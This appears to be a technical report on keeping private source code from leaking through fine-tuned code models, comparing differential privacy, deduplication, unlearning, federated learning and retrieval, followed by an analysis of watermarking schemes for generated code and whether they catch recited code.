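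The formal guarantee does not explain the result either. By the group-privacy rule, ε = 4 for one record becomes 20 for five copies and 400 for a hundred, and neither value limits an attacker in practice. The zeros are therefore an observation about one set-up. Part of the protection probably comes from training the large model on the small model's output, because a canary reaches the large model only if the small model writes it and the filters let it through. In a later experiment, Liu and colleagues ran the successor system, *PrivCode++*, with DP switched off and 100 copies of each canary. For canaries in both the task description and the code, the leakage rate was between 0% and 40% depending on the model, compared with 60% to 100% for ordinary fine-tuning.

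### When the task descriptions are private too

*PrivCode* treats the task descriptions as public, so the large model trains on the original descriptions in step 5 without noise and can memorise them word for word. Liu and colleagues justified this by saying that prompts are usually general instructions, but a firm might draw its descriptions from bug reports that name customers.

In the *PrivCode++* experiments, *PrivCode* leaked canaries when the assumption failed. With 100 copies of each canary in both the description and the code, it leaked one or two of the five canaries in every model. It leaked none when the canaries were only in the code.

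*PrivCode++* (ICML 2026) generates code without using the original descriptions. During DP training, an encoder compresses each private snippet into a vector of 768 numbers, a decoder turns the vector into eight artificial prompt tokens, and the small model learns to write the snippet from those tokens. A penalty keeps the vectors close to a standard bell curve, and a second term pulls each snippet's vector towards the vector of its own description. After training, the program draws random vectors from the bell curve, and the small model writes a snippet for each. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct then writes a description of each snippet, and the rest proceeds as in *PrivCode*.

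Of 50,000 snippets made this way, 29,855 passed the filters. When the small model wrote without the vectors, 94% of its snippets failed to run.

*PrivCode++* leaked no canaries in any setting with DP. Its quality was somewhat lower than *PrivCode*'s, with the four large models averaging 52.0 on HumanEval, 64.6 on MBPP and 22.0 on BigCodeBench. The difference varied widely between models. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored slightly higher than with *PrivCode* (68.3 against 66.5), but DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B scored much lower (41.5 against 56.1).

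Its privacy guarantee may have a gap. The term that matches snippets with descriptions is a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for telling the right description apart from others. If those others come from the same batch, each record affects its neighbours' gradients as well as its own. Clipping each gradient then no longer limits one record's total effect to *C*, and the real epsilon could exceed 4. The paper's privacy analysis treats training as standard DP-SGD and doesn't address this. A firm relying on the guarantee would need to check where the other descriptions come from.

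The membership inference results for Qwen aren't evidence that *PrivCode++* protects training data better than *PrivCode*. At a false positive rate of 10%, the attack caught 12.5% of the training examples with *PrivCode* and only 2.6% with *PrivCode++*. Random guessing would catch 10%, so an attack that catches 2.6% is a poor attack on that model.

A simpler fix for some firms is to keep *PrivCode* but write the task descriptions for steps 2 to 5 from scratch. The synthetic code may then be less like their own code.

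### Cleaning the data before training

The simplest protection is to leave secrets out of the training data. A scanner can replace passwords, keys and email addresses with placeholders without making the model less useful, since developers don't need it to know a password. In the canary test by Liu and colleagues, models without DP most often repeated strings with distinctive formats, such as IP addresses and passwords, which are also the easiest for a scanner to recognise.

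A scanner can't recognise `0.0137` as a trade secret, however, because it looks like any other number. This limits any method that depends on detecting secrets. One baseline in the *PrivCode* study first masks whatever a detector flags and fine-tunes on the result without DP, then fine-tunes on the original data with DP. It averaged 51.4 on HumanEval, a little better than direct DP, but anything the detector missed went through the first stage with no protection.

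The StarCoder2 results of Salerno and colleagues support removing duplicates, which also takes little effort and protects both business rules and passwords. Partial copies, such as a block that developers have pasted into many otherwise different functions, are harder to handle.

A firm can also predict which passages a model will memorise and remove them. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, measured each passage using only the base model. Their measures included how well the text compresses, how low a probability the model gives it, and how far the model's error on it falls after a single training step. They fine-tuned a model once to find which passages it memorised, then trained a classifier to predict this from the measurements.

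They tested the classifier on a million 128-token passages of public code, with Qwen-2.5 1.5B as the model. After one pass over the data, the model could complete 3.72% of the passages exactly when given the first 50 tokens. The table shows the rate after they removed some of the data and trained again.

| Data removed before training | Passages memorised |
|---|---|
| None | 3.72% |
| A random 10% | 3.65% |
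| The riskiest 1% | 3.04% |
| The riskiest 5% | 2.02% |
| The riskiest 10% | 1.87% |

Removing the riskiest tenth of passages only halved memorisation, although in a separate test on code the top tenth contained 86% of the passages that the model went on to memorise. If the two tests are comparable, removal should have left a memorisation rate of about 0.6%. The second run may have memorised passages that the first had not, in which case a firm should measure leakage again after removing the flagged passages.

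The loss of quality was small. Perplexity on unseen text from the same source rose by at most 1.6%, and scores on five general benchmarks moved by at most 1.7 points, though none of the benchmarks tested programming. Borkar and colleagues found that memorised passages usually shared far more short runs of tokens with the rest of the fine-tuning data than comparable passages did. An in-house logging call repeated in thousands of files has the same kind of overlap. When the data is code, a firm that deletes its riskiest passages may therefore delete some of the conventions it wanted the model to learn, so a person should review the flagged passages first.

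The method doesn't require a trial run of the full-sized model. A classifier that learned from a 0.5-billion-parameter model predicted, with an AUC of 0.909, which code a 14-billion-parameter model would memorise.

### Changing how the model trains

Some methods keep all the data but make verbatim copying harder. The goldfish loss, for example, leaves a fraction of the tokens out of the training loss, so the model is never trained to predict them. The method selects these tokens by a calculation on the tokens that precede them, so identical copies of a passage have the same gaps. When the model starts to reproduce the passage, its guess at each gap may be wrong, so its output tends to diverge from the original.

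The goldfish loss works well on prose. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on passages from books, each repeated 128 times. Its completions of most passages scored above 0.95 without the goldfish loss on Rouge-L, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, but stayed below 0.4 with it. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that the goldfish loss reduced exact copying in 70-billion-parameter models to about the level for text they hadn't trained on. A 405-billion-parameter model copied slightly more as training went on, probably because it had already memorised the missing tokens during pre-training. *Apertus* (2025) also reports a slight rise in copying in larger models at the highest repetition counts.

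Code is likely to be a harder case. A model that has never trained on the colon after `tier == "partner"` will still produce it, because it has learned Python's syntax. In `late_fee`, skipping tokens protects the firm only if the rate is among those skipped. If training skips one token in four, a one-token secret has a three-in-four chance of being trained on. Even if the rate is skipped in one file, the model may learn it from another file where it follows different code and isn't skipped. The method also targets verbatim copying, so it may do little about the functional copying that Meeus and colleagues measured.

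Early stopping ends training when signs of memorisation appear. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) compared its use in fine-tuning with the goldfish loss and a penalty on memorised runs of tokens, though not specifically on code.

| Method | Memorisation left | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 8.29% | 7.80% |
| Goldfish loss | 6.05% | 5.18% |
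| Penalty on memorised runs | 5.45% | 4.95% |

Early stopping was the worst on both counts, although it was still better than training with no precautions. It can't help much when a model memorises code quickly. Borkar and colleagues made only one pass over their data, and 3.72% of a million passages is still about 37,000.

LoRA seems to add some protection of its own. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.2 3B trained with the goldfish loss memorised less under LoRA than under full fine-tuning, especially when the data contained duplicates. Firms that already use LoRA get this benefit without extra work.

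### Removing a secret from a finished model

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer repeats particular data. A common technique reverses the usual training step on the unwanted text, making that text less probable, while ordinary training on other data preserves the model's skills. Gu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Sensitive Information Leakage in LLMs4Code through Machine Unlearning*, more than halved the rate at which the code model AIXCoder leaked sensitive information, with a negligible effect on code generation. The model learned to write variable names or abbreviations in place of the secrets.

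Halving the leak isn't enough for a live password, which the firm has to replace in any case. As a side effect, unlearning also made the models more likely to reveal sensitive information that the prompt hadn't asked for. A test that only prompts the models for the removed secret would miss this.

Older methods also make a model forget a whole text when only a small segment is secret, which is a problem for code. *Scrub It Out!* (2025) targets the sensitive segment instead. With a function like `late_fee`, the firm wants the model to forget one number but still know how to write a fee calculation.

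Unlearning also requires the firm to know what to remove, as *Apertus* points out. A firm with a list of its secrets could have deleted them before fine-tuning, and can still remove them more reliably by fine-tuning again on clean data than by unlearning. Unlearning makes most sense when the secret is in a base model that the firm can't afford to retrain.

### Keeping the data where it is

Several firms, or several divisions of one firm, may want a shared model without showing one another their code. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends only the changed weights. A coordinator averages them and returns the result for the next round. *A Survey on Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) presents this as a way to benefit from language models without compromising the confidentiality of code. The raw files do stay private,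 but the finished model can still reproduce their contents for every participant.

Chen and Jiang (2024), in *Promise and Peril of Collaborative Code Generation Models*, tested this on code. They used public Python repositories from Facebook, Microsoft and Google to stand in for three firms' private code. They then prompted the trained models with function signatures and comments, and looked for runs of at least six copied lines. The table gives copied lines as a percentage of all generated lines. The two federated methods differ in how they combine the participants' weights.

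| Source of the code | Pooled training | Federated (FedAvg) | Federated (FedYogi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.249 | 0.263 | 0.407 |
| Microsoft | 6.353 | 0.517 | 0.004 |
| Facebook | 0.023 | 0.066 | 0.019 |
| All three | 1.711 | 0.330 | 0.264 |

The bottom row suggests that federated learning cuts memorisation by a factor of five or six, but almost all of that reduction came from Microsoft's code, which contained many internal duplicates. Google's code leaked slightly more under federated learning than under pooled training. Removing Microsoft's duplicates might have achieved much of the same reduction without federated learning.

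Code that two participants share is especially hard to deduplicate because neither can see the other's files. For passages common to Microsoft and Google, the copying rate was 0.565% with pooled training and 0.552% or 0.480% with federated learning. The model was GPT-2, and even the best version solved fewer than 1% of programming problems on its first attempt, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

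More recent experiments on other kinds of text have given broadly similar results. *Simple Yet Effective* (2025) found that federated models memorised less than centrally trained ones, but clearly more than models that hadn't trained on the data. *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that tests that look only for exact copies of a single training sample are likely to underestimate leakage.

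Chen and Jiang also tried having firms train one model in turn. The last firm's code leaked most in every order they tested, reaching 8.1% when Microsoft went last. A single firm that already holds all its own code has no need for federated learning, and partners who use it also need DP or one of the other measures.

### Leaving the code out of the weights

The last option is for the firm to keep its sensitive code in a searchable index instead of training on it. When a developer asks for help, the software finds relevant snippets and adds them to the model's prompt. The model can follow an in-house convention because the prompt includes an example. Nobody can extract the code from the model's weights, since it was never used to train them.

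Retrieval also restores the access permissions that are lost in fine-tuning. Before searching, the software can check which files each user may read, so answers to a contractor draw only on that contractor's projects. If the firm deletes a file or withdraws someone's access, the change can take effect with the next question, whereas a fine-tuned model would need retraining.

Retrieval moves the risk to the index, the prompt and whoever runs the model. The index is a second copy of the code and needs the same permissions as the original, as the Copilot leak through Bing's index showed. The prompt contains private source code, so a cloud service that runs the model receives that code with every question. The provider can observe both the client's prompts and the generated code, and *NOIR*, by Nguyen, Ton and colleagues, proposes a system to hide both. A simpler option is to run an open model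 on the firm's own machines, which the firm must buy and maintain.

If the firm later fine-tunes a model on stored conversations with its assistant, the retrieved snippets enter the weights without their access permissions, which undoes the separation.

A model fine-tuned on thousands of files applies their conventions without needing examples in the prompt. With retrieval, the search has to find the right example each time and the model has to read it, which makes prompts longer and answers slower. Many conventions aren't secret, however, so a firm can fine-tune on ordinary code, after removing secrets and duplicates, and keep sensitive code such as pricing engines and trading algorithms in the retrieval index.

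### Choosing among the alternatives

| Measure | Leaks it suits | Main cost | Strength of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PrivCode* | Recited snippets and membership inference, where task descriptions are public | Lower quality, especially on tasks with many function calls; about twice the time of direct DP | DP for each snippet; weak for repeated code |
| *PrivCode++* | The same, where descriptions are private | Usually some further loss of quality | DP for each description and its snippet, if the contrastive loss respects clipping |
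| Removing secrets | Passwords, keys and personal data | A scan and some checking | Complete for each secret removed from every file; none for those missed |
| Removing duplicates or risky passages | Recited code, especially repeated code | Possible loss of in-house conventions | None; removing the riskiest tenth halved exact copying in one test on code |
| Goldfish loss | Long word-for-word copies | Some loss of quality | None; short secrets may escape the gaps |
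| Early stopping | Word-for-word copies that build up over several passes | More loss of quality than the goldfish loss in one comparison | None |
| Unlearning | A known secret in a model that is too costly to retrain | A list of secrets, extra training and new leak tests | None; other information may leak more |
| Federated learning | Raw files reaching partners during training | Coordination between partners | None against extraction from the shared model |
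| Retrieval with access control | Code crossing permission boundaries inside a firm | An index, longer prompts and possibly private hosting | No extraction from the weights; otherwise as strong as the access control and the host |

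## Watermarking generated code

Output watermarks let the holder of a secret key recognise what a model wrote. Researchers first developed them for prose, where they work fairly well, but code is much harder to watermark.

### The green-list method

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the method from which many code watermarks descend. At each step of generation, the software does four things:

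1. It feeds the previous token and a secret key into a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs.
2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a share γ of all tokens, often half.
3. It adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token, then converts the scores into probabilities.
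4. It draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

Adding δ multiplies the odds of drawing a green token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 for δ = 2. This raises a 50% probability of drawing a green token to 88%.

Detection requires the key but not the model. The detector works out the green list at each position of the suspect text and counts the green tokens. Someone who wrote *T* tokens without the key will have picked about γ*T* green ones by chance. The z-score measures how far the actual count, *G*, exceeds that number, in standard deviations:

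*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

At a threshold of *z* = 4, chance alone flags about 3 unwatermarked texts in 100,000.

Human-written solutions in three common sets of Python problems average 57 tokens, according to Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) in *Who Wrote this Code?* With half the vocabulary green, a function of that length would contain an average of 28.5 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √(57 × 0.25), or about 3.8. A z-score of 4 therefore requires 44 green tokens, or 77% of the function. A 200-token text needs only 129 for the same score, or about 65%.

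The method easily meets this threshold on prose. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated 200-token news passages with a small model at δ = 2. These averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the test detected 98.4% of the passages. Those it missed had low entropy, typically because the model was reproducing memorised text.

Code is repetitive, which can cause false alarms. A pair of neighbouring tokens gets the same colour every time it occurs. If the dot after `self` happens to be green, every `self.` in a Python class adds a green token, whether a person or a model wrote it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each distinct pair only once. This doesn't help when a thousand files begin with the same import block, because a key that happens to make many of the block's pairs green raises the score of every file. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), Fernandez,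 Sander and colleagues at Meta tested 50 keys on unwatermarked text and kept the one whose results came closest to chance. A firm could choose its key the same way, using its own human-written files.

### Distortion-free watermarks

The green-list method changes the model's probabilities, so it can make the model write something it otherwise wouldn't. A distortion-free watermark replaces only the random numbers that the software uses to draw each token, so the probabilities stay the same when averaged over keys.

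The best-known version is Gumbel-max sampling, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022. The software uses the key and the last few tokens to compute a number *r* between 0 and 1 for every candidate token. It then picks the token with the largest *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the token's probability.

Each token still wins with exactly its original probability. For a token with probability *p*, the value *r*^(1/*p*) is below *x* with probability *x*^*p*. The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − *p*, so all their values are below *x* with probability *x*^(1−*p*). The token's chance of winning is therefore

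∫₀¹ *p* *x*^(*p*−1) × *x*^(1−*p*) d*x* = *p*

The detector recomputes *r* for each token in the suspect text. If the writer didn't use the key, these values average 0.5. In watermarked text, tokens with a high *r* are more likely to be chosen, and a chosen token with probability *p* has an average *r* of 1/(1 + *p*). That average is 0.67 when *p* is 0.5, but only 0.503 when *p* is 0.99. A token with probability 0.99 would have been chosen with almost any *r*, so it provides almost no evidence of a watermark.

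An example from *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) shows why the definition averages over keys. A model gives "warm" and "cold" equal chances of completing a sentence about the weather. Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over keys, the chance is still 50%, but under any single key one word is more likely than the other.

Fernandez and colleagues note that with Gumbel-max watermarking, the model always gives the same answer for the same key and prompt. A developer who asked a coding assistant for another suggestion would get the first one again. Newer schemes try to restore the variety. OpenAI's textGrain limits how much of the model's randomness the watermark may use. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes a Gumbel-max watermark that uses several hidden sets of keys.

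### Why code is hard

In `late_fee`, a good model gives the colon after `tier == "partner"` a probability of about 0.99. If the colon is on the red list, δ is 2, and green tokens hold half of the remaining 1%, the chance of a wrong token rises from 1% to about 4%. A slightly odd word does little harm in an essay, but a missing colon stops the whole program from running. Lee and colleagues show a real case in which the watermark put `sum` on the red list and `mean` on the green list. The model, which was about to write `return sum`, wrote `mean` instead, and the program failed.

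A weaker bias does not change the colon, but the colon then gives no evidence because it is green only half the time. If 20 of the 57 tokens in a function are free choices and the watermark turns all 20 green, the other 37 add about 18.5 green tokens by chance, for a total of 38.5 and a z-score of about 2.6. For the average count to reach 44, at least 31 tokens would have to be free choices, and `late_fee` has only about 30 tokens in total.

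Distortion-free schemes don't break programs, but they have the same shortage of evidence. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) found in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* that when Llama and Mistral models did routine tasks, one token had at least half the probability in over 90% of steps. A Gumbel-max detector that averages *r* and allows a false positive rate of 0.1% could just detect a 57-token function if every token had a probability of 0.62. If every token had a probability of 0.95, it would need about 4,800 tokens.

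Lee and colleagues tested a distortion-free watermark on StarCoder. The model's pass@1 on HumanEval was 33.6%, compared with 33.4% without the watermark, but the detector's AUC was 0.489, no better than guessing. When they made the model's choices more random, the AUC rose to 0.733 and pass@1 fell to 19.3%. Without a watermark, pass@1 at that setting was 18.3%, so the extra randomness caused nearly all of the fall. Detectors of machine-written code that don't rely on a watermark had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.61.

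### Marking only the uncertain tokens

Lee and colleagues' method, SWEET, applies the green-list bias only at steps where the model's entropy is above a threshold, so the colon in `late_fee` keeps its normal probability. The detector also ignores low-entropy tokens, which is equally important. In the example with 20 free choices, all green, SWEET counts 20 green tokens out of 20, and the z-score rises from 2.6 to 4.5.

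The detector now has to estimate how uncertain the model was at each position, which means running a language model, a step the original method didn't require. Lee and colleagues report that a smaller substitute model works and that the detector doesn't need the original prompt.

"Who Wrote this Code? Watermarking for Code Generation" (2023) compared SWEET with the plain green-list method on StarCoder. The comparison used the setting for each method that gave the best detection while lowering the model's score by about a tenth, with a false positive rate below 5%.

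| Benchmark | Pass@1, no watermark | Pass@1, green list | Detected, green list | Pass@1, SWEET | Detected, SWEET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 29.6% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 83.5% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 34.5% | 17.8% | 33.8% | 59.0% |
| DS-1000 (data science) | 26.3% | 23.9% | 15.2% | 23.7% | 38.4% |

SWEET clearly outperformed the plain green list, but it still missed most of the data science code. When Lee and colleagues required an AUC of at least 0.9, pass@1 on that benchmark fell to 18.8% with SWEET and to 8.6% with the plain green list.

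These results are now mainly of historical interest. StarCoder solved about a third of the problems, and stronger models are usually more certain of their next token, which leaves SWEET fewer tokens to watermark. The 5% limit on false positives is also loose. With half the vocabulary green, a 57-token function needs 35 green tokens to be flagged as watermarked at 5%, but 41 at 0.1%.

*TTMark* (2026) marks pairs of tokens instead of single ones to get more evidence from the same text. In low-entropy text, this multiplies the z-score by about √2, which is equivalent to doubling the length of the function, since the z-score grows with the square root of the length.

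### Using the grammar to choose where to mark

Changing a high-entropy token can break the code. Kim, Park and Han (2026) found in *Marking Code Without Breaking It* that keywords and other tokens critical to syntax often have the highest entropy. At the start of a line, `if`, `for` and `return` may all be plausible, and the choice changes what the function does. Their method, STONE, marks only tokens that play no part in the syntax. They report that the watermark preserves correctness in Python, C++ and Java and remains easy to detect.

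Leaving the syntax alone doesn't prevent every error, though. The number after `balance *` in `late_fee` is also a high-entropy token. If a watermark pushes the model towards a different number, the function still runs but charges the wrong fee. A firm that adopts such a scheme should check how the scheme treats numbers and text strings.

*Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026) also varies the strength of the bias, in this case according to each token's role in the program, and the detector takes the same roles into account. A parser follows the code as the model writes it, so the watermark never favours a token that would be a syntax error. Running the parser at every step slows generation slightly. *SynMark* (2026) uses similar syntax rules and embeds a message of several bits, so the watermark can carry an identifier. On HumanEval, with three code models, it broke fewer programs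 than the other watermarks in the comparison, and its messages were easier to recover.

A firm that uses someone else's model can't adjust the probabilities. *PromptMark* (2026) instead uses a prompt to get the model to choose names and comments that begin with letters from a green list. The model tries again until the program works and the mark is strong enough. The detector uses only those first letters. Its AUC ranged from about 0.90 to 0.98, and about 90% of the programs kept their correct behaviour. Breaking one working program in ten would be a serious drawback for most firms.

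### Changing the code after generation

Another approach adds the watermark after generation, by editing the program in ways that don't change what it does. The edits don't depend on how certain the model was, which avoids the main problem with watermarking code. Most of these schemes apply fixed rules, but *SWaRL* (2026) also describes neural versions, in which a trained network inserts the mark.

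*MATRIX* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) carries its watermark in both variable names and equivalent constructs. For example, Python can often fill a list with either a loop or a one-line expression called a comprehension, with the same result. Each place where such a swap is possible holds one bit, which is 1 if the program has the altered form and 0 if it has the ordinary one. The software sets the bits to satisfy equations that only the key holder knows.

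For example, suppose a program has three such places, with bits *a*, *b* and *c*. The secret rule is that *a* + *c* is even if the first bit of the message is 0 and odd if it is 1, and *b* + *c* encodes the second bit in the same way. The software can write the message 01 by setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 0, 1, 0 or to 1, 0, 1. It picks one at random so that the same message doesn't always produce the same pattern. The real system adds error correction and treats names and constructs as two separate channels, either of which is enough for detection.

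Nie and colleagues tested MATRIX on Python code from GPT-4 and StarCoder. It detected between 97% and 100% of the marked programs, with false positive rates between 0% and 3.05%. Watermarking broke at most 0.14% of programs. On the StarCoder programs, SWEET detected only 32% and 41%, far below its results in Lee and colleagues' test, perhaps because the threshold was stricter.

The researchers left out programs of fewer than five lines because short programs have too few places to edit, so the three-line `late_fee` wouldn't have been in the test. When they tried a longer message with 7-bit codes, they could mark only 361 of 760 programs, though the detector found all 361. ACW, an older scheme that also edits finished code, managed three.

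ACW checks for its watermark by applying its edits again. If nothing changes, the edits were probably already there, so code that a person happened to write in the edited form looks watermarked. The version that Nie and colleagues tested also took about 16 seconds per program, compared with 0.2 for MATRIX, because it calls a separate refactoring service. If that service runs outside the firm, the firm has to send it private code.

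A mark with few bits can also distinguish only a few owners. MATRIX gives each organisation its own equations. In a simulation with several organisations, it attributed up to 8% of the programs in a test set to the wrong one, though in some sets it made no such errors. A scheme from July 2026 hides a 24-bit identifier, enough for about 16.8 million values. It encodes each bit in many variable names and choices between equivalent constructs, then recovers the bit by majority vote. In a test on 1,750 Python files, it detected every mark and produced no false positives. A mark of that size needs many names and constructs to change, so it suits whole files better than single functions.

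Renaming can break code in ways that benchmark tests may not reveal. Python programs can pass an argument by name, as in `late_fee(balance=100, tier="partner")`. If a watermark renames the parameter `balance`, that call fails, even though a test that passes arguments by position would succeed. A firm should restrict renaming to variables inside a function, or run its own full test suite on the marked code.

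### Meta's test of watermarking by rewriting

The study by Fernandez and colleagues is the best check on these high detection rates because it used a strict false positive rate and counted broken programs separately. The researchers had a language model rewrite 1,138 Python programs with a watermark active. Of these, 164 came from HumanEval and averaged 180 tokens, and 974 came from MBPP and averaged 80. Gumbel-max gave the best balance between working code and detection. The green-list method and SWEET lost correctness faster as the watermark became stronger.

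They then ran Llama models of different sizes at several temperatures. Higher temperatures make a model's choices more random. The table gives the share of rewritten programs that still passed their tests, and the share of those working programs that the detector caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Llama model | Working, temperature 1.0 | Detected, temperature 1.0 | Working, temperature 1.4 | Detected, temperature 1.4 |
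|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 59% | 1% | 16% | 29% |
| 3.2, 3 billion | 81% | 1% | 53% | 13% |
| 3.1, 8 billion | 92% | 3% | 71% | 29% |
| 3.3, 70 billion | 92% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

The 8-billion-parameter model gave the best result at the highest temperature, with a detection rate of 29% and a pass@1 of 0.71, so only about 21% of its programs both worked and were detectable. The 70-billion-parameter model's code still worked but carried no usable watermark at any temperature. Its typical working program had a p-value of about 0.36, meaning that an unmarked program would show at least as much evidence of a watermark about a third of the time.

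The detection rate is much lower when only working programs are counted. At the highest temperature, the detector caught 72% of the smallest model's output, but most of those programs were broken. Broken programs often repeat the same code or text, which inflates the detection rate.

The larger model's output carries less watermark signal because its predictions are more certain. By the formula 1/(1 + *p*), a token with probability near 1 gives almost no evidence of the watermark. Raising the temperature helps little when the alternatives have very low probability. A temperature of 1.4 lowers a probability of 0.99 to about 0.96, but lowers 0.9999 only to about 0.9986. A better code model is therefore likely to be harder to watermark during generation.

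Rewriting is an unusually hard test, however, because the model is given the original program and can nearly always copy the next token safely. In one of Meta's examples, the 8-billion-parameter model rewrote a function that finds non-prime numbers and changed little besides renaming `divisor` to `i` and `verdict` to `result`. The p-value was 0.0033, which would count as a detection at a false positive rate of 1% but not at 0.1%. A model that writes new code from a description has more freedom, so its watermark may be stronger than these results suggest, by an amount that depends on the task.

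The researchers also tested the idea behind SWEET's detector, which is to ignore low-entropy tokens. On passages from Dickens, this helped in only some settings, and the typical gain never exceeded 20%.

### Comparing the claims

| Test | Code | False positive rate | Detected | Effect on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWEET, by Lee and colleagues | StarCoder's answers to three sets of Python problems | Under 5% | 38% to 84% | Pass@1 down 0.8 to 4 points |
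| *PromptMark* | Programs written under special prompts | Not fixed; AUC about 0.90 to 0.98 | Not comparable | About 90% kept working |
| MATRIX, by Nie and colleagues | Python from GPT-4 and StarCoder, five lines or more | 0% to 3.05% | 97% to 100% | At most 0.14% stopped working |
| Gumbel-max rewriting with Llama 8B, by Fernandez and colleagues | 1,138 short Python programs | 0.1% | 29% of working programs | 71% kept working |
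| The same, with Llama 70B | The same | 0.1% | 0% of working programs | 90% kept working |

The gap between 29% and nearly 100% comes partly from a difference in method, since MATRIX can add a mark no matter how certain the model was of its output. A firm that controls its coding assistant and wants to mark whole files should probably look first at schemes that edit the finished code.

The false positive rates of MATRIX and Meta's detector aren't directly comparable. MATRIX's 3.05% is 5 false alarms among the 164 HumanEval programs. Even zero false alarms in a sample of that size would be compatible with a true rate of 1.8% (at 95% confidence), and showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 unmarked programs with no false alarms. The 0.1% for Meta's detector comes from statistical theory, which the researchers checked against 1.5 million Wikipedia documents, a much larger sample but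 not one of code.

MATRIX's false positive rate also depends on how people write code. The scheme treats a program as unmarked if none of its names or constructs is in the altered form. One altered form adds an underscore to the end of a variable name. Some Python programmers do this anyway, and scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, does it throughout. In a firm with a similar convention, the detector could flag many human-written files. At a rate of 3.05%, a repository with 100,000 human-written functions would produce about 3,000 false alarms, compared with 100 at 0.1%. Nie and colleagues found that requiring both channels to show the mark lowered the rate considerably.

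Ordinary rewriting of code also weakens many watermarks, so detection rates on untouched output are usually the best case.

### What the large providers do

Large providers now watermark code, mainly because the EU AI Act has required providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable form since 2 August 2026.

*OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the watermark OpenAI announced in October covers both code and prose generated in the EU. According to 樊, it is on by default in the EU for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while companies that use the models through the API can choose whether to use it. At a false positive target of 1%, the detector caught about 95% of 400-token psychology passages and 80% of 200-token ones. It did noticeably worse on mathematics, where there are few ways to write the same thing. Code is likely to have the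 same problem. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that models launched since 2 August carry the mark in every product, including the coding tool Claude Code. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that code generally has less watermarking than other text because the software doesn't apply the mark where a different token would break the program. Any mark in code is in arbitrary choices, such as the wording of comments, so a developer who strips the comments from a file may unintentionally remove much of the evidence.

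A firm can't use these marks to identify its own code. OpenAI gives only approved researchers and organisations access to its detector, and Anthropic was still preparing a detection service when it announced its watermark. Neither mark identifies the customer, so code that a firm's developers generated with Claude carries the same mark as code from any other Claude user. To add its own mark, a firm has to run the model itself, add the mark through prompts or edit the code after generation.

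## Whether an output watermark stops or reveals a leak

A watermark on a firm's coding assistant can disrupt the recital of private code, or mark the recited code so that the firm can recognise it later, only if the model has a choice of tokens. A model that has memorised a passage has almost no choice, because it gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) likewise argues that verbatim quotation leaves no opportunity to insert a mark.

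### Copying a 50-token passage

Suppose a model gives each token of a 50-token private passage a probability of 0.99. Half of the 50 tokens are green and half are red, and at each step the remaining 1% is split evenly between green tokens and red ones. Without a watermark, the model copies the whole passage about 60% of the time. With the green-list method and a bias of δ, the probability of the right token when it is red becomes

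0.99 / (0.99 + 0.005 + 0.005 × e^δ)

At δ = 2, the model picks the right token with probability 0.9594 if it is red and 0.9943 if it is green. The chance of copying the whole passage, with 25 tokens of each colour, is 0.9594²⁵ × 0.9943²⁵, or about 31%. This is about half the chance without the watermark, but someone who asks ten times still has about a 97% chance of getting the passage at least once.

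The copy also carries no watermark. It has 25 green tokens out of 50, so its z-score is 0, below the detection threshold of about 4. The average z-score over all attempts, including those with copying mistakes, is about 0.25. Nearly all of that comes from the mistakes, where the bias made the model choose a green token instead of the one in the private text. Text this predictable would have to be about 13,000 tokens long for the average z-score to reach 4.

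More basically, no detector can tell an exact copy from the firm's own file, because a detector works from the text and the key, and the text is the same in both. If the detector flagged the copy, it would also flag the original, which a person wrote.

In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a model with a bias of 2 continued a sports report by reciting the opening of the real article. The output scored −1.13, meaning it had slightly fewer green tokens than chance would give.

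The effect of the bias depends on how firmly the model has memorised the passage. The table repeats the calculation for several biases, and for a passage whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9999.

| Bias | Chance of a full copy at 0.99 per token | Chance of a full copy at 0.9999 per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 31% | 98.8% |
| 5 | About 1 in 1.4 million | 83% |
| 10 | Less than 1 in 10⁵¹ | About 1 in 100 million |

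A bias of 10 makes an exact copy practically impossible in either case. But the calculation doesn't depend on whether the passage is private. A model may give a token a probability of 0.99 because it memorised the file or because Python's syntax allows little else. If the colon after `tier == "partner"` is red and the bias is 10, the model writes it less than 1% of the time. The bias would therefore make fifty tokens of ordinary, predictable, correct code as hard to produce as the fifty private ones.

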